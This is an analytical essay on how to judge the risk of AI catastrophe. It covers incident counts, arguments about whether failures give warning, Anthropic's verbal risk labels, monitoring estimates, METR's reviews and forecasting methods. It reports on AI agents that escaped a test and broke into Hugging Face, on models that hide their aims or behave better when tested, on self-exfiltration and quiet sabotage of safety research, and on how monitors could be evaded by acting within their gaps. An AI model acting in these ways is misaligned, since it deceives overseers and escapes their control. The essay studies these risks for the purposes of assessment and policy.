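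The best available evidence shows some link between lesser accidents and deaths, contrary to Marriott's near-total rejection of one, but it does not support Heinrich's ratio. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 to see whether a mine's accidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. Each permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death by 6.6, and each reported accident without injury raised them by 8%. Much of this was because mines where people work more hours have more accidents of every kind. After Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked and the other types of accident, a disabling injury raised the odds by 37% and an accident without injury by 2%. Injuries of intermediate severity no longer predicted deaths.

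Accidents without injury may have remained informative because about three-quarters of them were falls of rock from the roof or face of the mine, which could easily have killed someone. Yorio and Moore also found that the result depended on how they graded severity. The official injury categories did not produce a clear triangle, but grading by lost working days did. They concluded that preventing lesser accidents should reduce deaths by an unknown proportion.

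AI developers also have trouble telling precursors from harmless faults. Using OpenAI's forbidden-shortcut test to predict unsanctioned attacks in AISI's simulation would have put GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in the wrong order.

### The argument for a break

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that evidence from today's failures may not carry over to a superintelligence. A comment under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* reproduces the fullest version of their argument, which runs as follows:

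1. Today's AI systems can neither kill everyone nor prevent people from changing their goals, so people can correct their mistakes.
2. A sufficiently powerful system could do both, which would make its first serious failure permanent.
3. Such a system would also face a choice that no earlier system had, because it would know that an attempt to take over could succeed.
4. Researchers therefore can't test their methods in the conditions that matter. They can only extend their earlier results with a theory of how AI minds change as they grow more powerful, and that theory is itself untested.

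Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to choosing a dictator. To find out whether a colleague called Bob would abuse absolute power, someone could first make him mock dictator of a town. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could still remove him, so his good behaviour would reveal little about what he would do if he had an army.

This argument applies even if AI progress is perfectly smooth, because people will still at some point go from systems they can correct to systems they can't. *A non-review* defends gradual progress at length, but that alone does not answer the argument. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives the example of the Mars Observer, a space probe that NASA lost in 1993. Engineers could test the probe in a vacuum chamber and had learned from earlier missions, but no earlier probe had been exactly like it.

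The replies concern how much experience from one situation applies to another. Paul Christiano, quoted in a comment on *Irretrievability*, accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about it beforehand. Christiano expects trial and error to teach researchers a lot. Another researcher points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a new environment need not differ in any way that matters. *A non-review* adds that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss reactors and spacecraft that failed but not the many that worked.

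In one scenario from the same discussion, AI systems above a certain level of ability can reliably hide their aims, but taking over requires a much higher level. Researchers could then catch and study only the less capable systems. This experience could mislead them, because the systems they catch may differ from those that deceive successfully, and the number of known failures could fall while the danger grew.

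If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, alignment failures would fall into two clusters: faults and incidents that people survive and correct, and extinction. Few would fall in between, because an AI that expected to lose a conflict with humans would have good reason to wait. The chance of extinction would depend on whether anyone builds an AI that could win and whether it is aligned, and hardly at all on the number of smaller incidents.

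Their argument shows that experience could fail to carry over, but not that it will. Lawfare's review of the book lists three questions that it leaves open, including what happens before the first superhuman system.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will spread through society as earlier technologies did. Narayanan told a World Bank audience that its transformative effects would unfold "over decades" and that preparations for catastrophic risks were on track, though there was still work to do. He and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, the ability to absorb failures and recover from them. They think drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence would make matters worse.

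If AI is adopted slowly, the probability of a failure should fall smoothly and quickly as severity increases, because institutions would have time to learn from small failures before they trusted AI with anything that could cause a large one. But Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and do not give probabilities. A person could agree with them about the median and still put the chance of catastrophe at 10%.

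The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face also shows a limit to the protection that slow adoption offers. The agents escaped during an OpenAI test, so it made no difference how cautiously hospitals or banks were adopting AI.

### Many tolerable failures

Catastrophe might also come without any single disastrous event. Paul Christiano described one version in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. In this scenario, AI systems get steadily better at whatever people can measure, such as reducing reported crimes, while people gradually lose the ability to get what they actually want, such as less crime. Each fault is tolerable, and by the time people want to change course, they may no longer be able to.

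Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, break this path into steps in which people hand important decisions to AI, gradually lose influence, and then lose every realistic means of regaining it. Only the last step makes the loss permanent. A city that lets AI run its benefits office is not on the way to disaster if it still has staff who could take over and officials with the power to make the change.

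Not all of these risks come from alignment failure. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that they can build up without any single system behaving badly. Stix and colleagues describe a case in which the risk builds gradually but the harm is sudden. Society gives AI systems so much access that it enters a "state of vulnerability", which could last for years without incident until misalignment or an ordinary malfunction sets off a disaster.

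When harm builds up slowly, the probability of each severity level depends heavily on the time horizon. Nearly all the probability might lie in the lower levels over five years, while much of it could move to the top level over fifty. A distribution that sorts futures by their worst single failure would miss this change, because it would classify a future of permanent human powerlessness as "minor" if every individual failure had been minor. Forecasters can avoid this by also estimating how much control people will have at the end of the period.

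### What the incidents of 2026 can decide

The table lists what someone holding each position would probably have expected of 2026, and what should make them doubt that position. These expectations are inferences from the arguments, not published forecasts.

| Position | Shape | Expected in 2026 | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Smooth tail | Many minor failures and a few serious ones, growing in size | A catastrophe with no severe failures before it |
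| Break | Two clusters | Failures by systems that can't yet hide their aims or resist correction | Lessons from weaker systems that keep working on much stronger ones |
| Slow adoption | Smooth tail that thins quickly | Limited damage, followed by repairs and new rules | Failures that grow faster than institutions can respond |
| Accumulation | Slow drift | Failures that people tolerate while giving AI more access | People regularly taking decisions back from AI |

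The Hugging Face break-in fits all four rows. It was larger than earlier incidents, the agents did not hide it well enough to avoid discovery, the damage was limited, and companies went on using AI agents. Its details offer slightly more guidance. OpenAI discovered the intrusion late, which weakens the case for relying on institutions to catch failures promptly.

Such an incident should change most people's minds only a little. Suppose, for example, that someone considers a smooth tail and a break equally likely, and thinks a serious but limited incident in 2026 had an 80% chance of happening with a smooth tail and a 60% chance with a break. After the incident, they should raise their credence in a smooth tail from 50% to 57%. If they put the chance of catastrophe at 1% with a smooth tail and 20% with a break, their overall estimate falls from 10.5% to 9.1%. The incident is bad news about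 AI agents, but it is also weak evidence that people will get warnings. It might also lead them to raise the 1% or the 20%, which could cancel the fall.

Warnings help only if people act on them. *A non-review* concedes that people might explain failures away and end up having had "many shots and missed them all". Some commenters think this is already happening, because developers patch individual faults without fixing the underlying problem.

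The author also complains that no evidence from current systems seems able to change Yudkowsky and Soares's minds. One commenter who shares their concern did propose a test, that today's models should almost never fail at alignment tasks within their abilities, which the models don't yet pass. But the commenter said that even success would probably not change their own overall view, so the complaint is partly justified.

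### What a writer can infer from a count

A count of incidents shows that a kind of failure happens, and the details may reveal the conditions that produce it. To identify a trend, we also need to know how many occasions there were for the failure to happen and roughly how hard people looked for it. If Anthropic's next review of its cybersecurity tests found six hacking incidents instead of three, but covered twice as many occasions, a journalist could truthfully report that incidents had doubled, although the rate would be the same. A falling count could mean that models had improved, that fewer people were looking or that models had become better at hiding failures.

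An incident can also justify a higher estimate of the chance of similar failures, including somewhat worse ones with the same cause. For this purpose, a few precursors to serious failures are more informative than a large number of minor incidents. For example, one agent that evades monitoring deserves more attention than a thousand that exaggerate how well they did their work.

A writer can't use a fixed ratio to convert a number of incidents into a probability of catastrophe, since even Heinrich's ratio proved unreliable in the workplace. The lack of severe failures so far doesn't show that a catastrophe is improbable either, unless the writer assumes that severe failures would come before one. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step towards disaster does not automatically support the rest. The July break-in is evidence that agents can escape a test and attack a company, but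 not that they would resist being shut down or prevent people from recovering. A newspaper could accurately report that the break-in gives companies reason to expect more attacks of this kind, and that researchers disagree about whether it has any bearing on the risk of extinction.

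## Probability words and the risk labels of AI laboratories

Companies cannot determine the chance of a catastrophe by counting incidents, so they describe their own judgement of it in words, such as Anthropic's "very low" and "low". Research on similar words in intelligence work and climate science suggests that different readers will interpret them very differently.

### What readers take probability words to mean

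In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the CIA's Office of National Estimates, what the phrase meant. Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording how likely they had thought an attack was. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as he recounted in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*.

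Kent proposed giving such words fixed meanings. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, "probable" about 75% and "almost certainly not" about 7%, each with a margin on either side. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, later adopted a scale of this kind:

| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
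| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A published scale doesn't guarantee that readers will follow it. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from an IPCC report that used terms such as "very unlikely" and "very likely", and asked what probabilities the terms conveyed. People consistently chose values closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and their answers varied with their views on climate change. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside each term, people followed the scale more closely, whatever their views. Budescu and other colleagues found the same pattern in 24 countries in 2014. Many people gave answers outside the ranges even when they could see them.

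Adam Harris and Adam Corner reported in 2011 that people also assign a higher probability to the same phrase when it describes a more severe outcome. Earlier researchers had struggled to test this because severe events tend to be rarer, and readers take that into account. Harris and Corner therefore varied the severity of an event without changing how common it was. If the effect carries over to AI, readers will think extinction is more probable than a stray email when both are called "unlikely". The experiments concerned environmental risks, so the size of the effect for AI is unknown.

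On the IPCC scale, a 10% chance of human extinction is "unlikely" and just qualifies as "very unlikely", although Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is too high for the second label. American intelligence agencies now use "very unlikely" for anything from 5% to 20%. European guidance on medicines calls a side effect "very common" if it affects at least one patient in ten. Each scale suits the risks its users normally deal with, but a reader who knows only one will misread the others.

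The IPCC's terms are also too coarse for the worst outcomes. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both a 1% chance of extinction and a one-in-a-million chance. With 8 billion people alive, the first means 80 million expected deaths and the second means 8,000.

### Anthropic's labels from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic has published a series of verdicts on misalignment. The verdicts in Bowman and colleagues' pilot report of October 2025 and in the *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 are nearly identical. The *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) changed the wording slightly, and the *Risk Report* (August 2026) changed the label itself.

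| Date | Models | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mainly Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

None of these labels appears to have a numerical range. thezvi, who worked through all 186 pages of the August report, doesn't think "very low", "low" or "medium" has a strict definition, and calls the conclusion "kind of vibey" for that reason. This caused a practical problem in the April verdict. Anthropic thought the risk had risen, but not enough to leave "very low", so it had to add a phrase, and readers still can't tell whether the risk rose by a tenth or tenfold.

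The February and August labels are also hard to compare because they cover different failures. In February, Anthropic included models that tamper with its work "inadvertently" and models that make innocent mistakes where the stakes are high. The August assessment excludes honest mistakes, as thezvi points out. The label rose even though the class of failures narrowed, so the rise may understate how much Anthropic's view of deliberate misbehaviour changed.

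The Opus 4.6 report partly defines its probability words through examples. Anthropic would consider serious sabotage "very unlikely" if models couldn't reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people were heavily involved in checking their work. It would consider sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. Readers can learn from these examples what the company's judgement depends on, but not what probability it has in mind. "Plausible" hardly describes a probability, since people can find both a 5% chance and a 60% chance plausible.

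Anthropic also graded the safeguards against eight ways in which Opus 4.6 could contribute to a catastrophe as strong, moderate or weak. The summary table omits information behind some of these grades. For example, one of the eight is that the model copies itself to an outside server and keeps running there. Anthropic thought it "more likely than not" that its monitoring would detect a failed attempt, which means anything above 50%. In the summary table, this became "high odds of detection". That phrase may be fair, because Anthropic also expected such a model to fail much more often than it succeeded. If each failure had a 60% chance of detection, independently of the others, there would be a 94% chance of detecting at least one of three failures. But a reader can't tell from the table whether this is the reasoning.

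Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic thought that a model secretly doing poor work would be unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a particular safety experiment. Someone outside the company could dispute that number or try to measure it, which nobody can do with a "moderate mitigating factor".

### How Anthropic broke down the risk

In August, Anthropic defined the risk as the total catastrophic harm to be expected from misaligned behaviour after safeguards have done their work. "Low" therefore describes probability and severity together. Anthropic first set aside misalignment that somebody creates on purpose, for example by tampering with training data, and judged that risk low. It also argued that its eight pathways cover the threats well enough. It then divided what remained into three types:

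- **Known misalignment** is misbehaviour that Anthropic has reason to think its models probably have.
- **Unknown pervasive misalignment** would occur across a broad range of situations, so testers would ordinarily expect to see signs of it.
- **Unknown context-dependent misalignment** would appear only in situations narrow enough for testers to miss.

For the two unknown types, Anthropic considered only misalignment severe enough to contribute to one of the eight pathways. The risk from each type is then the product of three factors:

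risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Adding the three products gives the total. thezvi objects that this is only an accounting identity, true by definition and of little help unless someone can measure the factors. Anthropic graded most of them in words:

| Type | Probability | Harm if it exists | Will safeguards prevent the harm? |
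|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen it | Low | Likely |
| Unknown pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate grade | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown context-dependent | One grade for probability and harm together: low | Same grade | Likely |

Anthropic considers pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" based on four arguments, none of which it thinks is enough alone to justify that label. It thinks that its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment (the tests and investigations it runs on each model) each make such misalignment "unlikely". The other two arguments are that experiments in which it deliberately trained misaligned models provide evidence against the problem, and that its training processes would not have produced it. Anthropic thinks each of these makes misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

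Four moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose someone starts with a probability of 50%, and that each of two "unlikely" arguments alone would lower it to 20%, while each of two "somewhat unlikely" arguments alone would lower it to 35%. Together, the four would lower it to about 2%. If all four were the same argument in different forms, they would lower it only to 20%.

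The truth is probably somewhere in between, because several of the arguments share an assumption, which Anthropic calls Claim 1. This is the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods people use to check on them. If Claim 1 is right, Anthropic's not having found pervasive misalignment is good evidence that there is none. Otherwise, the models could just be hiding it well, and Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would also fail.

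The evidence for the third factor, the share of harm that safeguards fail to prevent, comes largely from monitoring inside Anthropic. The company argues that a model would need many attempts to do catastrophic damage, many of them where monitors could see, and that at least one would be caught and staff would then intervene. One monitor reads a quarter of the coding work in which a model might take a consequential action. If it were the only monitor and recognised half the sabotage it read, it would have a 12.5% chance of catching a single attempt and a 93% chance of catching at least one of 20 independent attempts.

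This argument is much weaker when a model needs to succeed only once, as it might when copying itself out of the company. Anthropic expects to prevent that too, but thezvi isn't convinced. The attempts may also not be independent, since a model that understood the gaps in the monitoring could act only within them. A monitor's warning also has to pass a second stage that filters out false alarms. This stage cut them by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real cases. Researchers then read about 50 of the remaining records by hand each week.

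### What the verbal grades leave open

Putting invented numbers into the formula shows how imprecise the words are. For simplicity, harm in the figures below means the chance of a catastrophe if nobody intervenes.

| Type | Lower reading of the grades | Higher reading of the grades |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% × 0.1% × 20% = 0.02% | 100% × 1% × 30% = 0.3% |
| Unknown pervasive | 1% × 50% × 40% = 0.2% | 5% × 50% × 40% = 1% |
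| Unknown context-dependent | 10% × 2% × 20% = 0.04% | 20% × 5% × 30% = 0.3% |
| Total | 0.26% | 1.6% |

Both columns are reasonable interpretations of the same grades, yet one total is six times the other. In both, pervasive misalignment accounts for most of the risk, although Anthropic considers it the least probable type. It would do the most harm if it existed, and Anthropic is less confident of stopping it.

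thezvi rejects the "somewhat likely" for preventing that harm. If a model were pervasively misaligned and nobody knew, Anthropic's tests would already have failed, and it would be strange to expect its other safeguards to work as well as usual. The formula allows for this only if the third factor describes how well safeguards would work in a world where the tests had missed the problem.

Even a small doubt about Claim 1 matters for the same reason. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the models do have strong covert capabilities, and that if they do, the chance of pervasive misalignment is 10% instead of 1% and safeguards would fail to prevent 90% of the harm instead of 40%. The risk from pervasive misalignment would then be 4.5%. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives an overall risk of about 0.4%, twice the 0.2% in the table.

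### Why the label rose

Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a risk label of "very low", but it chose "low" as a precaution because the incidents in cybersecurity tests had left it uncertain. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, had made it less sure that a model would become badly misaligned only if somebody trained it to be.

Anthropic was also less confident in its capability assessment of Model 2, its newest system, than in earlier ones because, it admitted, its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted in Axios).

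Greater uncertainty can be a sound reason to raise an estimate. Suppose an assessor thought the risk was 0.1%, then came to think there was a 5% chance that the reasoning was wrong and the risk was 10%. The average would rise to about 0.6%, even though 0.1% remained by far the most probable value. But uncertainty doesn't always have this effect. If the assessor instead decided that 0.05% and 0.15% were equally probable, the average would still be 0.1%.

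Readers of the August label can't tell whether Anthropic thought the expected harm had gone up or wanted a margin of safety around an unchanged estimate. The IPCC avoids this confusion by grading confidence on a separate scale.

Another, simpler reason for the overall rating of "low" was that Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. As thezvi notes, this rules out "very low" for the total, however strong the other arguments are. That would not follow if Anthropic used "low" more loosely for the parts than for the total, which nobody can check without defined ranges. thezvi would have been inclined to call the risk "medium".

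### METR's reviews

Anthropic has asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to review several of these assessments. In March 2026, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It also thought several of the claims behind this conclusion were weak without more analysis and experiments.

METR's main objection was that the alignment assessment might miss problems, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. The assessment had already missed some minor misbehaviour, and METR suspected that there was more. The objection matters more for some pathways than others, such as the one in which a model quietly does poor work on safety research. For that pathway, Anthropic had rated its monitoring as weak and relied mainly on evidence from the alignment assessment that Opus 4.6 was not inclined to behave this way.

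METR said it was more confident in the verdict because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is useful evidence about failures people would notice quickly, but much weaker evidence about quiet sabotage of research, which several of the pathways describe.

METR was more critical of another part of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), on the risk that AI could automate research and development. Anthropic had again concluded that the risk was very low, relying partly on a survey of its staff. METR found that the section did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the argument left out the danger from AI that greatly speeds up research without fully automating it.

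METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. METR accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, it also had information that the public did not, including five passages that Anthropic had redacted from an earlier report and answers to more than two dozen questions.

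A newspaper could truthfully sum up both reviews as "METR agrees that the risk is very low", but that would leave out most of what METR found. It also wouldn't tell readers how closely the two organizations agree, because neither Anthropic nor METR attached a probability to "very low". METR could have meant 0.01% where Anthropic meant 1%, much as Kent's colleagues all accepted "serious possibility" but meant different probabilities by it.

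METR's review of the August assessment followed in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers say they did not change their conclusions. A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes the result as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

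A METR staff member had separately tried to defeat Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those the company already knew about. thezvi at first took this as good news, then realised it meant Anthropic already knew of worse ones.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind word the risk

OpenAI mainly grades what its models can do. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has two levels, "High" and "Critical". They apply to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself, but not to misalignment. A model's level therefore doesn't show how well aligned it is, and a badly misaligned model could be too weak to reach either level. OpenAI's "Critical" isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's "low", because the first describes a capability and the second a risk.

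OpenAI also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, as Axios reported in August. "Cannot rule out" means only that the probability isn't zero. Someone could honestly use the phrase for a 2% chance or a 70% chance, and a cautious company will use it sooner than a careless one. When OpenAI does quantify misalignment, it usually gives frequencies, such as the 0.063% of coding tasks on which its monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour. Others can check these frequencies more easily than a phrase like "very low", but the frequencies don't cover catastrophes.

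Google DeepMind has put more weight on what its models can't do. Mary Phuong and colleagues at the company wrote in 2025 that a model which fails their tests of stealth and situational awareness is "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm by scheming. They presumably meant something much stronger than Kent's "almost certainly not", which would leave a chance of about 2% to 12% that the model is capable. Even on Kent's scale, the chance of harm would be lower than that, because a capable model might not scheme. DeepMind won't be able to use this wording once its models pass such tests, while Anthropic can still call the risk from a capable model "low" if it trusts the model's aims and its own safeguards.

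### Labels or ranges

The best argument for labels is that they don't imply more precision than the evidence supports. Nobody has measured most of the factors in Anthropic's formula, so a total of 0.26% would look far more exact than the reasoning behind it. A label also lets a company publish a verdict when its staff disagree about the number. Writing about automated research in August, Anthropic said it had no consensus on a specific likelihood, but called very large impacts "at least plausible" once AI can do nearly all the work.

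A wide enough range avoids false precision. A range of 0.01% to 1% shows readers that the estimate is uncertain by a factor of 100, while a label such as "very low" leaves them to guess how uncertain it is. A label also hides disagreement among staff, perhaps even from the staff themselves.

People can also check ranges without waiting for a catastrophe. If Anthropic had defined "low" as 0.1% to 1%, anyone could have seen that a low risk from engineered misalignment was incompatible with a total risk below 0.1%. Reviewers could say whether they agreed with the number or only with the word, and readers could see how far a risk had risen within a band.

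Some parts of the argument could be tested directly. If a company claimed that its monitors would catch at least 60% of sabotage attempts of a certain kind, a reviewer could plant 100 such attempts and count how many were caught. A reviewer couldn't test a claim that the monitors were "somewhat likely" to catch an attempt this way, because no result would clearly contradict it.

Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues found in a 2018 study of nearly 900,000 geopolitical forecasts that rounding them to the categories intelligence agencies use made them less accurate. This is some evidence that careful forecasters know more than a few verbal categories can express. But the forecasts concerned events that soon happened or didn't, so the forecasters could learn from their mistakes. Nobody has had that kind of practice with AI catastrophes, and the study does not justify distinguishing a 0.26% risk from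 a 0.3% one.

Bands that each cover a factor of ten would be more realistic, like those the European guidance on side effects uses below its "very common" level. A company could keep its label and print the band in the same sentence, because readers in Budescu's experiments understood the words better that way. It would also have to name the outcome and the period. For example, it could write, "We consider the risk that our current models contribute to more than a million deaths in the next year to be very low, by which we mean between 0.01% and 0.1%." If the company can't narrow the range that far, it can print a wider one.

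## Saying how little is known

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of doom from AI was "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (both quoted in Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). These remarks are compatible because the first gives an estimate and the second describes how much confidence anyone should have in it.

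Two estimates of the same size can deserve very different amounts of confidence. Suppose one tester has seen 100 failures in 1,000 runs of a model and another has seen 1 failure in 10 runs. Both estimate a 10% failure rate. If each then sees ten failures in a row, the first raises the estimate to about 11% and the second to 55%. A reader who sees only "10%" can't tell how many runs it is based on.

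### Randomness and ignorance

People can be uncertain because an outcome is random or because they lack knowledge. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) uses the standard terms, aleatory uncertainty for randomness and epistemic uncertainty for lack of knowledge. Aleatory uncertainty remains even when people have complete information. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing data, doubtful models or conflicting opinions, and research can reduce it. The paper reserves the word "ignorance" for the extreme case in which people can't even name the possible outcomes or a sensible range. Most other writers use it for any lack of knowledge.

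Andrew Lohn of the think tank CSET illustrates the difference with a die. In Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, somebody has seen only three of its six sides. One has a star and two are blank. Three similar questions about the next roll then have different answers:

| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How certain is a star? | 1/6 | Only one side definitely has a star |
| How likely is a star? | 1/3 | One of the three visible sides has a star |
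| Could a star come up? | 4/6 | Only two sides definitely don't have one |

Anyone who looked at the other three sides would give the same answer to all three questions, although the roll would still be random.

Research on AI can replace some ignorance with measured randomness. Lohn cites evidence that models that had started to deceive continued to do so 85% of the time. But researchers still don't know when a model would start, or how society would respond. He thinks ignorance accounts for most of the uncertainty about extinction and will for some time. The outcome may not be very random. If a training method would reliably produce safe superintelligence, or reliably produce dangerous superintelligence, a 10% estimate mostly reflects what people don't know about that method, much as the 3.1% impact estimate for the asteroid 2024 YR4 reflected what astronomers didn't yet know about its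 path.

### The case against giving a number

Some critics conclude that nobody should base policy on such estimates. The most detailed argument is in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in 2024. They object to using extinction estimates to justify public policy, especially policies that restrict people's freedom. They argue that a government that bans the open release of AI models, for example, owes the people it harms an explanation they can assess. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities for unique events, and they think forecasts of AI's progress can be useful.

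Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic: past cases, a theory, or a record of good judgement. They argue that all three fail for extinction by AI.

#### Past cases

Forecasters usually start from a reference class, a set of similar past events. A car insurer can use accidents among drivers in the same city, and its estimate might vary by 20% depending on which records it picks. To estimate the risk of extinction by AI, people have proposed using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

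Some forecasters use reference classes anyway. *forecasting ai overview* describes an estimate that starts from historical catastrophes and extinctions, on the grounds that most expert forecasters consider reference classes a strong baseline. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree.

But the choice of reference class can determine the estimate. Our species has survived for about 300,000 years, so by the rule of three its background risk of extinction is probably below about 0.01% per decade. If the class is instead the other human species that were alive 100,000 years ago, all of them have gone extinct. A reference class gives forecasters a starting point, but this premise still largely holds.

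#### Theory

Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a mass extinction, but they can estimate the chance of one. They can extrapolate from thousands of recorded small impacts to larger ones, and use physics to calculate roughly how much energy would darken the sky long enough to ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, which takes existential risk seriously, acknowledges that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom).

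*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, in which analysts start from expert judgement and revise it as evidence arrives. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and the model then passes a safety test. If a dangerous model is half as likely to pass as a safe one, the estimate falls to about 5%. But if a dangerous model would recognise the test and be just as likely to pass, the estimate stays at 10%.

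The method requires the analyst to state the assumption, so a critic can dispute it or look for evidence against it. It doesn't show which assumption is right, so the theory is still missing.

#### A record of good judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record on other questions doesn't make a forecaster credible on extinction. They say that a good record on elections wouldn't make someone credible on alien landings, and that nobody can score a forecast of extinction. They also argue that ordinary scoring barely penalizes people who exaggerate small risks.

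Two hypothetical forecasters answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she gives 1% for a one-in-a-million event. With one common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million questions to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead, and with another, around a trillion.

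These numbers are so large because the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred. They would be much smaller if both forecasters were asked about the same rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 independent possible accidents a 1% chance, and the other gives each a one-in-a-million chance. If the first were right, the chance that none of the accidents happened would be about 5%. With 1,000 possible accidents, it would be about 0.004%. Researchers can therefore identify people who exaggerate small risks if there are many such events and it is soon clear whether each one happened.

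Several projects now collect forecasts of this kind:

- Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, is involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO). As Harford describes it, AI systems forecast harms from AI that range from a thousand deaths or a billion-pound loss up to the death of 10% of humanity. They put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.
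- In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts forecasts a smaller AI disaster as well as one that kills more than 10% of the world's population.
- McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, to find questions whose answers would be informative about AI risk. They ended up with 75.

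Such forecasts are also useful before anyone can score them, because a series of them shows how opinion is changing. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute compares them to surveys that have tracked economists' expectations of inflation since the 1960s (80,000 Hours, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

But success on smaller harms is only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that nobody knows how quickly their accuracy declines on unusual ones. About a year earlier, they did much worse on questions like "if this happens, how likely is that?", which policymakers often need answered. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that an AI capable of taking over faces a choice no earlier system had,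 forecasters could be accurate about every smaller harm and still be badly wrong about extinction.

### The number behind a refusal

Governments still have to decide what to do about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. One reader objected in a comment on the essay that the uncertainty applies to both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader also wanted policies that would help if the risk were high.

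A decision can imply a probability even if nobody states one. Suppose a treaty would halve the chance of human extinction, but would also slow growth and delay medicines, which would be as bad as 10 million deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the treaty would do more good than harm if the chance of extinction were above 0.25%, because halving a 0.25% chance saves an expected 10 million lives. A minister who accepts these assumptions but rejects the treaty is acting as if the chance were below 0.25%.

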